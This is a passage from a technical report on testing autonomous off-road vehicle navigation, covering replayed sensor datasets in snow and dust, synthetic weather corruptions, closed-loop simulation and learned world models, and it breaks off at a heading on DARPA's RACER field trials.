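A team can record a robot's sensor data while driving it through one winter, then use the recordings to test any number of navigation programs under the same snow conditions. In this kind of test, called an open-loop test, the team first records data in the condition of interest, usually with a person driving. It then establishes the correct answer for each moment of the recording, called the ground truth, replays the recording to the software, and scores the output against the ground truth.

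The hardest part of testing on recorded data is often getting the ground truth. Testing software that estimates position requires the vehicle's real path. Testing a network that labels images or lidar points requires someone to label them first. For a planner, teams commonly use the path the human drove, which is only one of many acceptable paths.

### One forest in twelve visits

In *FoMo*, Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues (2025) drove a large robot in boreal forest near Quebec City, where about 6 m of snow falls each year. They repeated six routes over 12 visits between November 2024 and November 2025, covering 64 km in total. The robot carried two lidars, a radar, cameras and inertial sensors, and ran on tracks in winter and wheels the rest of the year. Snow lay more than 1 m deep in the open, and roadside snowbanks often exceeded 3 m.

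To get ground-truth positions, the team put three satellite receivers on the robot and a fourth at a fixed point, then corrected the logs after each run. The positions were accurate to centimetres on open roads but only to tens of centimetres under trees, although the processing software indicated millimetre accuracy. The team therefore chose mostly wide roads. The ground truth is least accurate under trees, where a vehicle would most need a backup for satellite positioning.

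The published comparison uses a 1.9 km route along forest roads. The software built a map from one visit, then had to find its position in that map using sensor data from another visit, without satellite data. The score is drift, which is the position error built up over a stretch of road divided by the length of the stretch. It is averaged over stretches of 100 to 800 m. A drift of 4% means 4 m of error per 100 m.

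The table gives drift in per cent with the map from 29 January. The wheel-and-inertial method uses no map and serves as a baseline. "Partial" marks runs in which the software reported less than 90% of the route.

| Visit | Conditions | Wheels and inertial | Lidar | Radar | Stereo camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Nov 2024 | Cloudy | 3.7 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 1.2 (partial) |
| 28 Nov 2024 | 40 cm of fresh snow | 4.6 | 4.8 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
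| 29 Jan 2025 | −19 °C, fresh snow | 15.3 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 Mar 2025 | Snowing, over 1 m on the ground | 4.6 | 4.3 | 32.3 | 7.6 |
| 26 Jun 2025 | Sunny | 3.9 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 20 Aug 2025 | Sunny | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.3 (partial) |
| 24 Sep 2025 | Sunny | 5.0 | 25.4 (partial) | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| 14 Oct 2025 | Sunny | 3.7 | 46.5 | 24.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 Nov 2025 | Night, rain | 4.6 | 4.3 | 9.3 | Too short to score |

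With a map made in January, lidar drift was 3.8% on the January data and 46.5% on the October data. In the October run, the software lost its position in a sharp turn at a junction of two roads, each about 10 m wide, where the map showed tall snowbanks that had since melted. Fresh snow had much less effect. Lidar drift stayed at about 5% when either the map or the run came from 28 November, just after a storm. Boxan and colleagues attribute the difference to the snowbanks, so testers should record how much the shape of the surroundings has changed since mapping, as well as the snow depth.

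The snowbanks were missing in August as well as in October, yet drift in the August run was only 4.0%. The same mismatch between map and forest made the October run fail but not the August one, and one run per date is too few to estimate how often it would cause a failure.

The stereo camera had the lowest drift of any method on four complete runs, partly because its software was the only one of the four that could recognise a place it had already passed and correct its earlier path. It also failed to report the whole route three times. On 21 November, an abrupt turn by the operator broke its tracking, so its 1.2% drift covers only the second half of the drive. Drift scores should therefore be reported with the share of the route they cover. On 3 November, with extra lamps on the robot, the software found too few matching features in the images. The site was both dark and wet during that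 visit, so it is unclear which condition caused the failure.

Radar did worst on average, even though its signal passes through snow and dust. This radar measures in a single plane, which works poorly on hilly ground, and its software overestimated sharp turns. Boxan and colleagues note that radar still works well across seasons when a vehicle only has to repeat a taught route, because the vehicle then only needs its position relative to the nearest part of the path. The drift score understates radar's value for repeating routes.

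The wheel-and-inertial baseline beat both lidar and radar on six of the nine dates. Its worst result came in January, when the robot got stuck in fresh snow and its tracks spun. The baseline can't replace a map, because 4.6% over 800 m is 37 m of error and nothing corrects it. But it is a useful comparison, because wherever a map-based method does worse, the vehicle would have done better to ignore its map.

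All four methods rely mainly on geometry and hand-designed features, not learning, and the lidar method failed just because some snowbanks melted. If a learned controller fails on the same recordings, testers need to run a conventional method on them too before concluding that learning caused the failure.

Recordings also tend to under-represent terrain that would stop the vehicle, because they cover only the ground it managed to drive. In FoMo, melting snow in April restricted the robot to the paved sections, deep snow forced it off one steep trail onto an alternative, and battery trouble cut short two visits. Only the easiest route, a 300 m loop, has data from all 12 visits.

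### What the off-road datasets leave out

Four other recent datasets differ in where and how they were recorded. ORAD-3D, described in earlier sections, was recorded from a car in China. *STONE Dataset* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes from a tracked robot driven around farmland, lakes, hills and construction sites near Seoul. *MS-DOTT* (Subramanyan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the ground just in front of the robot and adds a thermal camera and radar to the usual sensors. *GO* (Jiang, Viswanath and colleagues, 2025) covers forest and trails at a US Army research site.

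| Dataset | Vehicle and amount | Period | Night | Rain, fog or snow | Satellite positioning faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo | Large robot, 64 km | One year | One visit, in rain | Snow, rain | Tree cover |
| ORAD-3D | Car, 57,808 frames | Spring to winter | Yes | All three | Simulated afterwards |
| STONE | Tracked robot, 50,878 frames | Not stated | Yes | None | None reported |
| MS-DOTT | Wheeled robot, 3 km | Not stated | 5 of 11 runs | None reported | None reported |
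| GO | Wheeled robot, 10.26 km | Two days in May | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Recorded datasets cover night better than other hard conditions. Subramanyan and colleagues list 14 off-road datasets, including their own, and eight include night data. Their comparison has no column for weather or temperature. One of the 14, M2P2, targets driving in the dark.

The five datasets include almost no severe cold. FoMo's coldest visit averaged −19 °C, and the other four papers give no temperatures. Cold below −20 °C made the automatic exposure on FoMo's rear camera fail, producing a plain white image. A truck working at −40 °C would be well outside the conditions in these datasets.

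None of the five datasets contains jammed or deliberately false satellite signals. FoMo's comparison withholds satellite data from the software, which tests a complete outage. Min and colleagues shift the recorded routes in ORAD-3D to imitate poor positioning, then have a network plan a path from the shifted route and the lidar data. Testers could imitate spoofing in a similar way. Since they know the true path, they can add a false displacement that grows by, for example, 0.1 m every second and replay the result. That would test how the navigation software responds to spoofing, but not what a real receiver would output under attack. Cold is harder to add afterwards because it affects batteries and hydraulics, which are not part of a replay.

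Dust clouds appear in some of FoMo's summer recordings, but they are unusable because nobody measured or labelled them. ORAD-3D has no label for dust. Jiang and colleagues chose radar and thermal cameras partly because other sensors fail in dust and smoke, but they list no runs in either.

A large dataset can also contain very few independent samples of a given condition. ORAD-3D's test portion has 343 snowy frames. An average sequence in the dataset has about 400, so all the snow in the test could come from a single 100 m drive, in which successive frames are nearly identical. Scores are also pooled across conditions. On finding drivable ground, a camera-only network scored 70.3%, ahead of two that combine several sensors. However, 22% of the test frames are dark, and the paper gives no separate score for them, so readers can't tell whether the camera-only network kept its lead at night.

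These percentages are mean intersection over union (mIoU), the usual score for labelling tasks. For each class, testers divide the area that both the prediction and the true labels assign to the class by the area that either assigns to it, then average the results over the classes.

STONE's ground truth deserves a closer look, because a formula produces it. Software divides the mapped surface into 20 cm cubes and computes the height, slope and roughness of each, which together form a vector F. It then measures how far F lies from the cubes that the robot drove across, whose mean is μ and covariance Σ:

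D² = (F − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (F − μ)

With the 95% limit that Park and colleagues give as an example, a cube counts as potentially traversable if D² is below about 7.8. This makes labelling easy and correctly separates low grass from dense bushes. But the formula does not include the strength of the ground, so a bog as flat as a path gets the same label as the path, and the test would score a network as correct for recommending driving into it. This kind of test therefore cannot detect the hazard of thawed mud, which leaves the sensors working perfectly.

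Vehicle size and speed further limit what these recordings can test. Most public off-road datasets come from small robots or cars, and Otsuki and colleagues point out that large construction machines have different viewpoints, sensing ranges and blind spots. They name AutoMine, recorded from mining trucks, as one of the few relevant exceptions. The robots were also slow, averaging about 0.6 m/s in MS-DOTT and reaching about 4 m/s in GO. MS-DOTT's timing scatter between sensors is typically 63 milliseconds. At its average speed, the robot travels less than 4 cm in that time, but on a truck at 10 m/s the same scatter would misplace objects by 63 cm.

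### Training a network to recognise dust

In *Airborne Particle Classification in LiDAR Point Clouds Using Deep Learning*, Stanislas, Nubert and colleagues (2019) parked a small robot in 19 outdoor scenes and scanned each one with and without dust or fog in the air. Anything that appeared only in the dusty or foggy recording had to be particles, so software could label 16,247 scans with little human help. They then trained networks on nine of the scenes and tested them on eight others.

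The networks could use the position and brightness of each point, and whether a pulse's strongest and last echoes came from the same distance. When the distances differ, there is often a cloud in front of something solid. The best network used position and echoes. 94% of the points it labeled as particles were particles (its precision), and it found 95% of all particles (its recall). Its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 94%. An earlier network from the same line of work had found 97% of the particles, but its precision was only 37%, so most of the points it removed were solid ground or objects.

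Removing the dust particles reduced the position error from 17 cm to about 2.5 cm when the team matched dusty scans to a clean one. In an obstacle map, the best network prevented 96% of the false obstacles and deleted 0.4% of the real ones. A second network, which classified 20 cm cubes instead of single points, prevented 89% and deleted only 0.1%. Its F1 score was lower, at 91%, but it might well be the better choice near people, since deleting a real obstacle can cause a collision, while a false one leads to a needless stop. The test doesn't show whether the deleted obstacles included people or were minor objects such as twigs.

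The robot stood still in every recording, so the results don't cover vibration or the dust a moving vehicle raises. All the data also came from one lidar model. Stanislas and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not extend to other particles, sensors and places.

Conventional filters remain competitive. Otsuki and colleagues chose the brightness filter for their dump truck partly because methods that examine neighbouring points generally take too much computing time. *IDSOR* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) combines brightness with the spacing of neighbouring points and adjusts both for distance. It uses no trained network, and it kept precision and recall above 90% on real recordings of winter driving. Researchers are still developing learned filters. *LIORNet* (2026), for example, trains a snow filter without human labels. These figures come from different particles, sensors and places,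 so they don't show whether learned filters are better. A developer choosing between the two types would have to run both on dusty recordings from the site and count the real obstacles each one deletes.

### Adding bad weather by computer

When testers lack recordings made in degraded conditions, they can alter clean ones. Software adds fog or snow to a lidar scan, or removes some of its beams. The objects stay where they were, so the existing labels remain correct, and testers can repeat the same scene at several severities. Researchers call these alterations synthetic corruptions.

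In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) tested networks that label every lidar point as road, vehicle, person and so on. They trained the networks on clean road data and then applied eight corruptions, none of them dust: fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, interference from other lidars, incomplete echoes and a simulated change of sensor.

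Their main measure is the mean corruption error (mCE):

CEᵢ = Σₗ (1 − Accᵢₗ) / Σₗ (1 − Baselineᵢₗ)

mCE = (CE₁ + CE₂ + … + CE₈) / 8

Accᵢₗ is the network's mIoU under corruption i at severity l, which runs from 1 to 3, and Baselineᵢₗ is the mIoU of a reference network, MinkowskiNet, on the same data. An mCE of 100% therefore means that the network makes as many errors as MinkowskiNet. A lower mCE doesn't necessarily mean that a network loses less accuracy in bad weather, because it may already have been more accurate in clear weather.

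On the corrupted version of SemanticKITTI, a road dataset, a network called FRNet scored 50.6% in fog, compared with 55.9% for the reference network. Its corruption error for fog is therefore (1 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.559), or 112%. For motion blur it is (1 − 0.549) / (1 − 0.329), or 67%. FRNet's corruption error averages 99.5% over all eight corruptions, which ties with a network called KPConv for the best result. In this average, FRNet's strength in motion blur makes up for scoring worse than the reference network in fog, snow and interference.

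The average is even more misleading on nuScenes, a second road dataset. The reference network has the best mCE there, but in snow it scores 40.4%, the lowest of the seven networks tested, while FRNet scores 66.5%. An Arctic mine that chose among them by mCE would get the one that performed worst in snow. Testers should report each condition separately and use the average only for a first look, if at all.

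Accuracy in clear weather can also hide a serious weakness. FRNet had the highest ordinary score on clean SemanticKITTI data, but with the labels merged into broad groups, it scored only 55.6% on people and cyclists, compared with 83.5% for the reference network.

Abou Haidar and colleagues then ran the networks on real recordings from Paris, some of them in rain. Of the networks trained on SemanticKITTI, the reference network did best, at 33.3%. KPConv scored 22.1% and FRNet 3.4%, although the two had tied on synthetic corruptions. The Paris data came from a different lidar with half as many beams. When that change of sensor was simulated, FRNet had beaten the reference network by 51.1% to 46.1%. The city and weather also changed in the real test, so the sensor wasn't the only difference. But FRNet scored 28.5% in Paris after training on nuScenes, which uses the same lidar as the Paris data,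 so the sensor probably explains much of FRNet's drop. For an off-road developer, a synthetic sensor test would be weak evidence that a trained network will work on a truck with a different lidar.

### Synthetic scores against real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether synthetic corruptions of camera images are a good stand-in for real ones. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and scored them on Cityscapes images with 15 types of synthetic corruption and on real photographs of similar streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. If the synthetic corruptions are a good stand-in, networks that score well on the synthetic images should also score well on the real photographs.

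| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The square of the correlation between two scores is the share of the variation in one that a straight-line fit to the other explains. Scores on synthetic snow explain about 75% of the differences between networks in real snow. Scores on synthetic fog explain only 12% of the differences in real fog, and scores on the brightness corruption explain 7% of those at night. The low figure for brightness is unsurprising because the standard corruption makes images lighter. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it can predict.

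Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and could spare researchers collecting images in bad weather. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same laboratory, repeats the claim. The benchmark covers 76 networks that label images and 61 that detect objects, and finds that robustness has improved more slowly than accuracy on clean images. The claim seems fair for choosing between many networks on general robustness, but the separate correlations weaken it for a safety argument about fog or darkness.

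Correlation also measures only how networks score relative to one another, so a synthetic test can rank them correctly while making all of them look far better than they would be in real snow. The study tested only cameras on urban roads at one medium severity, so it offers no evidence about lidar, dust or rough ground. Before relying on synthetic dust, a developer should record some real dust, measure its transmittance, and check that the software fails at about the same density in both.

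### Errors that build up, and recovery

Some errors do build up in a replay. In FoMo's October run, the lidar software's mistake at the junction affected every later position estimate. The robot stayed on the road because a person was steering. If the software had been driving, the same mistake could have sent the robot into the trees within seconds.

Replaying recorded data can't show whether a controller's steering error is harmless or dangerous. Suppose two controllers each choose a heading 1° too far left on every recorded frame. They get identical scores because every frame shows the view from the middle of the track. On the ground, the first controller detects after 10 m that it is 17 cm off centre and steers back. The second keeps its heading and is 1.7 m off after 100 m, perhaps with a wheel over the edge. Published planning scores have the same limitation. The best planner that Min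 and colleagues tested predicted paths that ended an average of 2.1 m from where the human driver went, but no vehicle followed them. An error of that size may not matter on a wide field, but it would on a narrow embankment.

Such scores can also penalise caution. If the driver kept driving through thick dust, a controller that stops scores worse the farther the driver went, even though stopping may have been right.

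A replay can also be paused while slow software catches up, which is not possible with live data from a moving truck. On the kind of computer robots carry, none of the networks that Abou Haidar and colleagues tested for robustness processed scans as fast as its lidar produced them. FRNet processed 2.5 SemanticKITTI scans per second. At that rate, a truck moving at 10 m/s would travel 4 m between results. A score that compares each scan with its own labels does not account for this delay.

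Recovery after losing position is the hardest thing to judge from a recording. When FoMo's stereo software lost track of the vehicle's position, it tried to recover it by recognising places on the map, and the operator's driving kept bringing such places into view. A vehicle steering itself might turn away from them or stop in front of a blank snowbank. It might also do better than the replay suggests by reversing to the last place it recognised. Only a closed-loop test can show which it would do.

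## Driving tests in simulation

A simulator lets the controller steer without risking a real vehicle. At each step, the simulator calculates what the sensors would measure from the vehicle's current position and passes the result to the controller. A model of the vehicle then turns the controller's steering and throttle commands into a new position, which the simulator uses to calculate the next measurements. The test therefore includes the off-track views that recordings lack.

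Simulation has two other advantages. Testers can change one condition, such as the density of a dust cloud, while keeping every rock in the same place. Because they built the scene, they also know the correct output at every stage of the stack, including the clean lidar scan that nobody has in a real dust cloud. When a simulated truck hits a barrier, they can check whether the lidar scan, the map or the path went wrong first.

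### Changing exactly k factors

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) uses this control to test networks that steer a car from camera images. The tests cover only ordinary roads, so for off-road work the method is more useful than the numbers.

They describe each environment with five labels:

e = (scene, season, weather, time, actors)

Each environment is labelled by scene (rural or urban), season (one of four), weather (dry, rainy or snowy), time (day or night) and actors (cars or animals), which gives 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 environments. A k-factor test differs from the training environment in exactly k labels. For a network trained on dry rural roads on summer days with cars, the same setting at night is a one-factor test, and a rainy city on a summer night with cars is a three-factor test. For any single training environment, 8 others differ in one factor,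 24 in two and 34 in three, though some combinations, such as snow in summer, hardly occur.

The simulator, VISTA, redraws recordings of real drives from the simulated car's viewpoint. The table shows how much performance fell, on average, compared with the training environment.

| Change from training | Drop (%) | Sum of the separate drops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2 | – |
| Day to night | 31.0 | – |
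| Cars to animals | 10.3 | – |
| Dry to moderate rain | 6.9 | – |
| Urban and night | 28.6 | 62.2 |
| Urban, rain and animals | 22.3 | 48.3 |
| Spring to summer, and night | 81.0 | Not available |

The drop in performance from two combined changes is not the sum of the drops from each. Switching to a city and to night together reduced performance less than either change alone, which Mallak and Maalouf suggest may be because street lighting makes some edges visible again. Changing season and time together caused a far larger drop. A tester who had run only the single changes could not have predicted either result.

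Some of this may come from the recordings, because matching their labels does not hold the road or the amount of training data constant. One network, trained on rural summer days, succeeded in 60.6% of runs in a dry city by day, 80.7% in the rain and 84.8% at night. Rain and darkness presumably don't make a city easier to drive in, so the dry daytime recording may have had harder roads. The 81% drop must come from networks trained in spring, and the spring-trained network that the paper describes learned from 5 recordings, compared with 14 for the main summer networks.

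*Fail2Drive* (2026) tests driving in CARLA, a widely used road-driving simulator. It avoids the first problem by pairing each altered route with an unaltered one at the same location and with the same traffic. Off-road testers could do the same by running each dusty or dark test on a track that the controller has also driven in clear daylight.

The networks differed most when several factors changed at once. Some used features from a foundation model, a large network already trained on general image collections. These succeeded in 85–90% of runs with three factors changed. The best network without such features fell from 100% in its training environment to 63% after one change and 49% after three. But these changes are counted only relative to the driving data, and the foundation model's training images almost certainly included city streets and night scenes.

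The short runs and slow image processing make the 85–90% success rate less impressive. Each run lasted 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or 6.7 seconds. If failures were equally likely throughout a drive, a network that completes 90% of these runs would complete only about 39% of one-minute drives. The most successful network needed about 2.4 seconds to process each image, so the simulator must have waited for it. A truck moving at 10 m/s would travel 24 m between commands.

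Training data mattered as well as network design. Among networks trained on five recordings each, one trained only on winter snow succeeded in 98% of tests that changed one factor, compared with 65% for one trained on summer recordings. When three factors changed, the rates fell to 40% and 36%. This is mildly encouraging for a mine with long winters, since its own recordings would include plenty of snow.

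### From rain to collision

*Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*, by Carruth, Goodin and colleagues, reports a three-year study at Mississippi State University for the US Army that tracked errors through an entire off-road software stack. The paper is undated but cites work from 2022, and its neural network is old by current standards. It is still useful because the team ran the same software in simulation and on a real vehicle.

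In the first phase, a simulated Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle, drove at 10 m/s towards a barrier 1 m high and 2 m wide. It had to steer around the barrier and return to its lane. Over 3,000 runs, the team varied rain from 4 to 28 mm/h, dust over nine levels from none to opaque, and random position error from 0.2 to 1.4 m. They also varied lidar noise and camera resolution.

The team compared three ways of finding the barrier. The first was a rule that divided the ground into 50 cm cells and marked a cell as an obstacle if its highest and lowest lidar points differed by more than 50 cm. The second applied the same rule to distances from a stereo camera. The third used a neural network, adapted from SqueezeSeg, to label each lidar point. The team had trained this network on thousands of scans from the same simulator.

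All three failed more often as the rain increased. The learned method did worse than the simple lidar rule, and the stereo camera did worst of all. Stereo errors grow with the square of distance:

Δz = Δd · z² / (f · b)

Here z is the distance, Δd the size of a pixel on the sensor, f the focal length and b the distance between the cameras. With the study's values, an error of one pixel shifts the measured distance to a surface by 6 cm at 10 m and by 1.3 m at 45 m. The method is already inaccurate at long range, and rain makes it worse.

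The result for the learned method is harder to generalise because the test used one early network and one large, simple obstacle that suits a height rule. The simulated rain also leaves out false returns from raindrops. Still, rules can beat newer learned software too. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a road-driving comparison over 28 kinds of safety-critical event in which a rule-based planner succeeded in 81% of cases and the best of 20 learned controllers in 62%. This is another reason to test a conventional method alongside a learned one.

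The study's most important finding is that no component's average error strongly predicted whether the vehicle would complete the course. The simulator provided the truth at every stage, so the team could measure the average error in the lidar points, the estimated position, the map and the path. Map error correlated clearly with position error but only weakly with lidar error. Averaging is probably part of the reason the scores did not predict completion strongly, because small errors throughout a scan can be harmless, while a nearly perfect scan can still be wrong at the few points that show the barrier. Testers who set a limit on a component's average error still need to test the whole stack's driving.

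The dust levels run from 1 to 8 in arbitrary units, so nobody can reproduce level 5 on a haul road. Defining the levels by transmittance would have solved this problem.

### What 32,400 simulated runs found

In the second phase, the team kept the lidar rule and compared three conventional planners. They tested each planner at six speeds, on two surfaces and with nine obstacle widths. They ran each combination 100 times with slightly different starting positions, for a total of 32,400 runs.

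Two of the planners hit the obstacle far more often at low speed than at high speed. The obstacle stood in the middle of the lane, so either side was equally good, and these planners sometimes put off choosing until it was too late. The third planner had a penalty for switching sides and committed earlier. Few field teams would have looked for danger at 3 m/s, and finding the fault by chance on a real vehicle would have taken many runs. Simulation works best for this kind of fault because the fault lies in the software's logic and does not depend on the fine details of dust or soil.

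Soft soil had no effect on the failure rate in these runs. The simulated ground had about twice the minimum strength the vehicle needed to cross it once, so it could slow the vehicle but was not soft enough to trap it.

### Two hundred runs on gravel

In the third phase, the team put the software on a real MRZR and drove it 50 times at each of four speeds along a gravel road with a cardboard box in the way. They then recreated the runs in simulation, where the vehicle never failed, although the real one had failed 12 times.

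| Target speed (m/s) | Real runs | Failures | Causes listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 1 collision |
| 7 | 50 | 4 | 3 out of bounds, 1 stopped and would not continue |
| 9 | 50 | 2 | 1 collision, 1 out of bounds |
| 11 | 50 | 5 | 2 collisions, 1 out of bounds |

"Out of bounds" means that the operator stopped the vehicle as it headed for a ditch. Carruth and colleagues attribute most failures to localisation, mainly at start-up. The vehicle calculated its heading from two satellite receivers on opposite corners, which occasionally gave the wrong heading when switched on. The breakdown does not fully support "most". It gives causes for only three of the five failures at 11 m/s, and five of the ten failures with a listed cause were out of bounds. Wrong headings were still probably the largest single cause, and the simulator never produced one.

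The simulator included position errors in the first phase, but they were random and changed from one reading to the next, so they partly cancelled out over time, which a wrong heading at start-up does not do. Simulated positioning errors therefore have to behave like the real ones.

The team could simulate a fault once they knew about it. The real vehicle passed the box on the left in 48 of 50 runs at 5 m/s, probably because the two receivers were slightly misaligned. When the team added this misalignment to the simulator, the simulated vehicle also went left in 48 of 50 runs. Developers could add field failures to the simulator in the same way and test them at other speeds and in other places.

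Summer dried out the field and cut short the planned soft-soil comparison. The team completed 50 runs at 5 m/s but only four at higher speeds. None failed, but the simulator overestimated how fast the vehicle could go. It left out the 8–15 cm deep ruts that held the wheels on the same line and the mud, up to 45 kg, that stuck to the vehicle. Its soil formula was also meant for undisturbed ground, while the site was a freshly tilled rice field.

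The physical runs support the simulator's speeds and paths on gravel. The team could not reproduce any of the rain or dust tests in the field, so the simulator's results in those conditions remain unchecked.

### When a simulated pass means little

More recent experiments have measured how often a simulated result holds on hardware. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, added patches of noise to the camera images of a small wheeled robot that steers with a neural network. They tested each of 60 sets of patches twice in simulation and compared the results with runs on the real robot.

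| | Robot left the track | Robot completed the lap |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted failure | 58 | 3 |
| Simulation predicted success | 28 | 31 |

The simulation's predictions of failure were right 95% of the time, but when it predicted success, the real robot left the track in 28 of 59 cases (47%). The simulated track was a large oval and the real one was a tighter U shape, which left the robot less room to recover. Some of the 28 misses were therefore due to the difference between the tracks rather than to the simulator. An off-road team would have the same problem, because its test site will never match the simulated one exactly.

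*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares the same controller on the same track in simulation and in reality. In a test of control alone, the controller succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and 8 of 10 real ones. Ten runs are too few to estimate the size of the gap, but the controller did worse in reality, as on the gravel road. Another controller, tested with the robot's own perception, was 11% slower on a real indoor circuit than in simulation.

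All this suggests that a simulated failure is a good reason to fix something or to try the condition on the real vehicle, but that a simulated pass is weak evidence until the team has checked the simulator against real runs in that condition.

Real hardware can also replace part of the simulation. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares pure simulation with tests on a small vehicle, including vehicle-in-the-loop testing, in which a real vehicle responds to a simulated scene. The study divides the gap between simulation and reality into actuation, perception and behaviour. To test how cold hydraulics affect actuation, engineers could have a truck that has stood outside at −40 °C steer around simulated obstacles in an empty yard. The steering delay would be real, but hitting a simulated obstacle would cause no damage.

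### Newer off-road simulators

*MILER* (2026) notes that research on moving controllers from simulation to real vehicles is scarce for off-road driving compared with urban driving. Simulators have improved, but each covers a different part of the problem.

MineLoop is the simulator closest to a haul truck's working conditions. In *UnsDrive*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026) built it from drone surveys of open-pit mines. It simulates loading, hauling and dumping, with heavy-vehicle dynamics and adjustable dust, fog, rain and darkness. The best of five learned planners completed 68.6% of its runs. On recorded data from the same simulator, its predicted paths collided in only 0.1% of cases, so this open-loop score was a poor indication that nearly a third of its drives would fail. However, the five planners ranked in the same order by open-loop path error as by driving score.

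Researchers could use MineLoop to answer many of the questions in this report, but the published scores pool all conditions, so they don't show whether dust or darkness caused the failures. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran no tests on physical trucks, so nobody yet knows whether a real truck would fail where the simulated one did.

Other simulators model the ground more realistically but produce less realistic images. *Verti-Bench* (2025) uses Chrono, a physics engine that can calculate how tyres deform soil, but leaves photorealistic camera images out of its scope. It runs only slightly faster than real time, so tens of thousands of runs take a long time. Its terrain has a resolution of 1 m, which is too coarse to represent a wheel rut. CARLA has the opposite weakness. *DGT-Map* (2026), which trained and tested a traversability network in CARLA, lists deformable soil, loose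 rocks and mud among the things the simulator does not fully capture. It also gave the network the vehicle's exact position, so its tests excluded the fault that sent the MRZR towards the ditch.

A controller can transfer well from simulation to the real world when the two sites are alike. Wu and colleagues trained their controller in a simulated forest with traffic barrels as obstacles, then drove their full-scale vehicle in a similar forest with similar barrels. This is useful evidence about that forest, but it doesn't show what the controller would do in snow or dust.

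A learned model of the vehicle can make simulation much faster. *Verti-WM* (Pan, Xu and Xiao, 2026) combines a network for firm ground with a partly physics-based model for soft ground. Training a controller took 1.4 hours in this model and 33.5 hours in Chrono. The two controllers did about equally well when tested in Chrono, completing 19 and 18 of 20 runs respectively. On soft ground, the model's predicted position was off by an average of 0.64 m after 1.6 seconds. The maximum speed in its training data was 4 m/s, so a vehicle would cover at most 6.4 m in that time, and the error is at least 10% of the distance.

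Pan and colleagues also built a version from 70 minutes of real driving on an indoor test course. A controller trained in this version completed four of five real runs, while one transferred directly from simulation completed two of five. The difference is promising but could easily be chance. The model also needs a correct map of the ground's height and type, so it can't show what happens when dust or darkness makes the map wrong.

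### Learned world models as test environments

Some developers now replace the whole simulator with a world model, a network that generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the vehicle's action. A world model needs no hand-built scenes and can produce convincing snow or fog. Min and colleagues built one for off-road scenes in extreme weather and lighting, but they meant it as a source of extra data, not a test environment.

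The strongest evidence that world models can be used to evaluate a controller comes from road driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) ranked six versions of the company's driving software in generated scenes and on real cars, and the rankings matched. The correlations were −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The minus signs presumably mean that one score counts good outcomes and the other bad ones. With only six versions, the second correlation's magnitude could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. *X-World 1.6* (2026), another road-driving model, reports only its road testers' qualitative impressions.

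Ranking software versions on a road is also easier than predicting whether a truck will get stuck. The simulator Xiaomi uses for training moves the car with a simple linear model, which doesn't account for wheels sinking into the ground. The car would therefore cross a realistic-looking generated bog as if it were asphalt.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that developers must test a world model before they use its results as safety evidence. A world model learns p(o′|o,a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the present observation o and action a, from recordings of people driving. Its predictions are reliable only for actions those people took, and a controller under test may take others. Off-road recordings rarely include the dangerous actions that a safety test most needs to cover, such as driving into a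 bog.

They propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones before it:

| Level | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated scenes look realistic and stay stable |
| L1 | Different actions lead to different outcomes |
| L2 | The model is valid within stated conditions and for a stated time, and detects and refuses anything outside them |
| L3 | Testers can tell a failure of the model from a failure of the controller |
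| L4 | Results within the stated conditions match results in the real world |

The driving model with the better images followed commanded actions less well than the other model tested on the lower levels. Realistic images of dust are therefore poor evidence that a world model can be used to test driving in dust. Xiaomi's correlations are the kind of evidence L4 requires, but they cover only two road manoeuvres.

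World models also tend to obscure the point at which a controller starts to fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on robot arms handling objects. It used pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a small change, such as moving a basket, sharply reduced the robot's success rate in a conventional simulator. On one of the two sets of simulated tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the drop.

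Driving may differ from handling objects, but tests in unfamiliar conditions are largely meant to find where a controller's performance drops sharply. A world model that shows a gradual decline instead would make a controller look safe in dust that is too thick for it. Before using a world model, a developer could drive the real vehicle at two dust densities, one just below the point where the controller fails and one just above, and check that the world model reproduces the drop.

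## Field trials of autonomous vehicles in harsh terrain

In a field trial, a vehicle drives itself over real ground while a person, aboard or nearby, stands ready to take over. Trials can reveal faults that nobody thought to simulate, such as the wrong headings at start-up that sent Mississippi State University's vehicle towards a ditch. But trials are slow and expensive, and many published ones cover only a few kilometres.

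### DARPA's RACER programme

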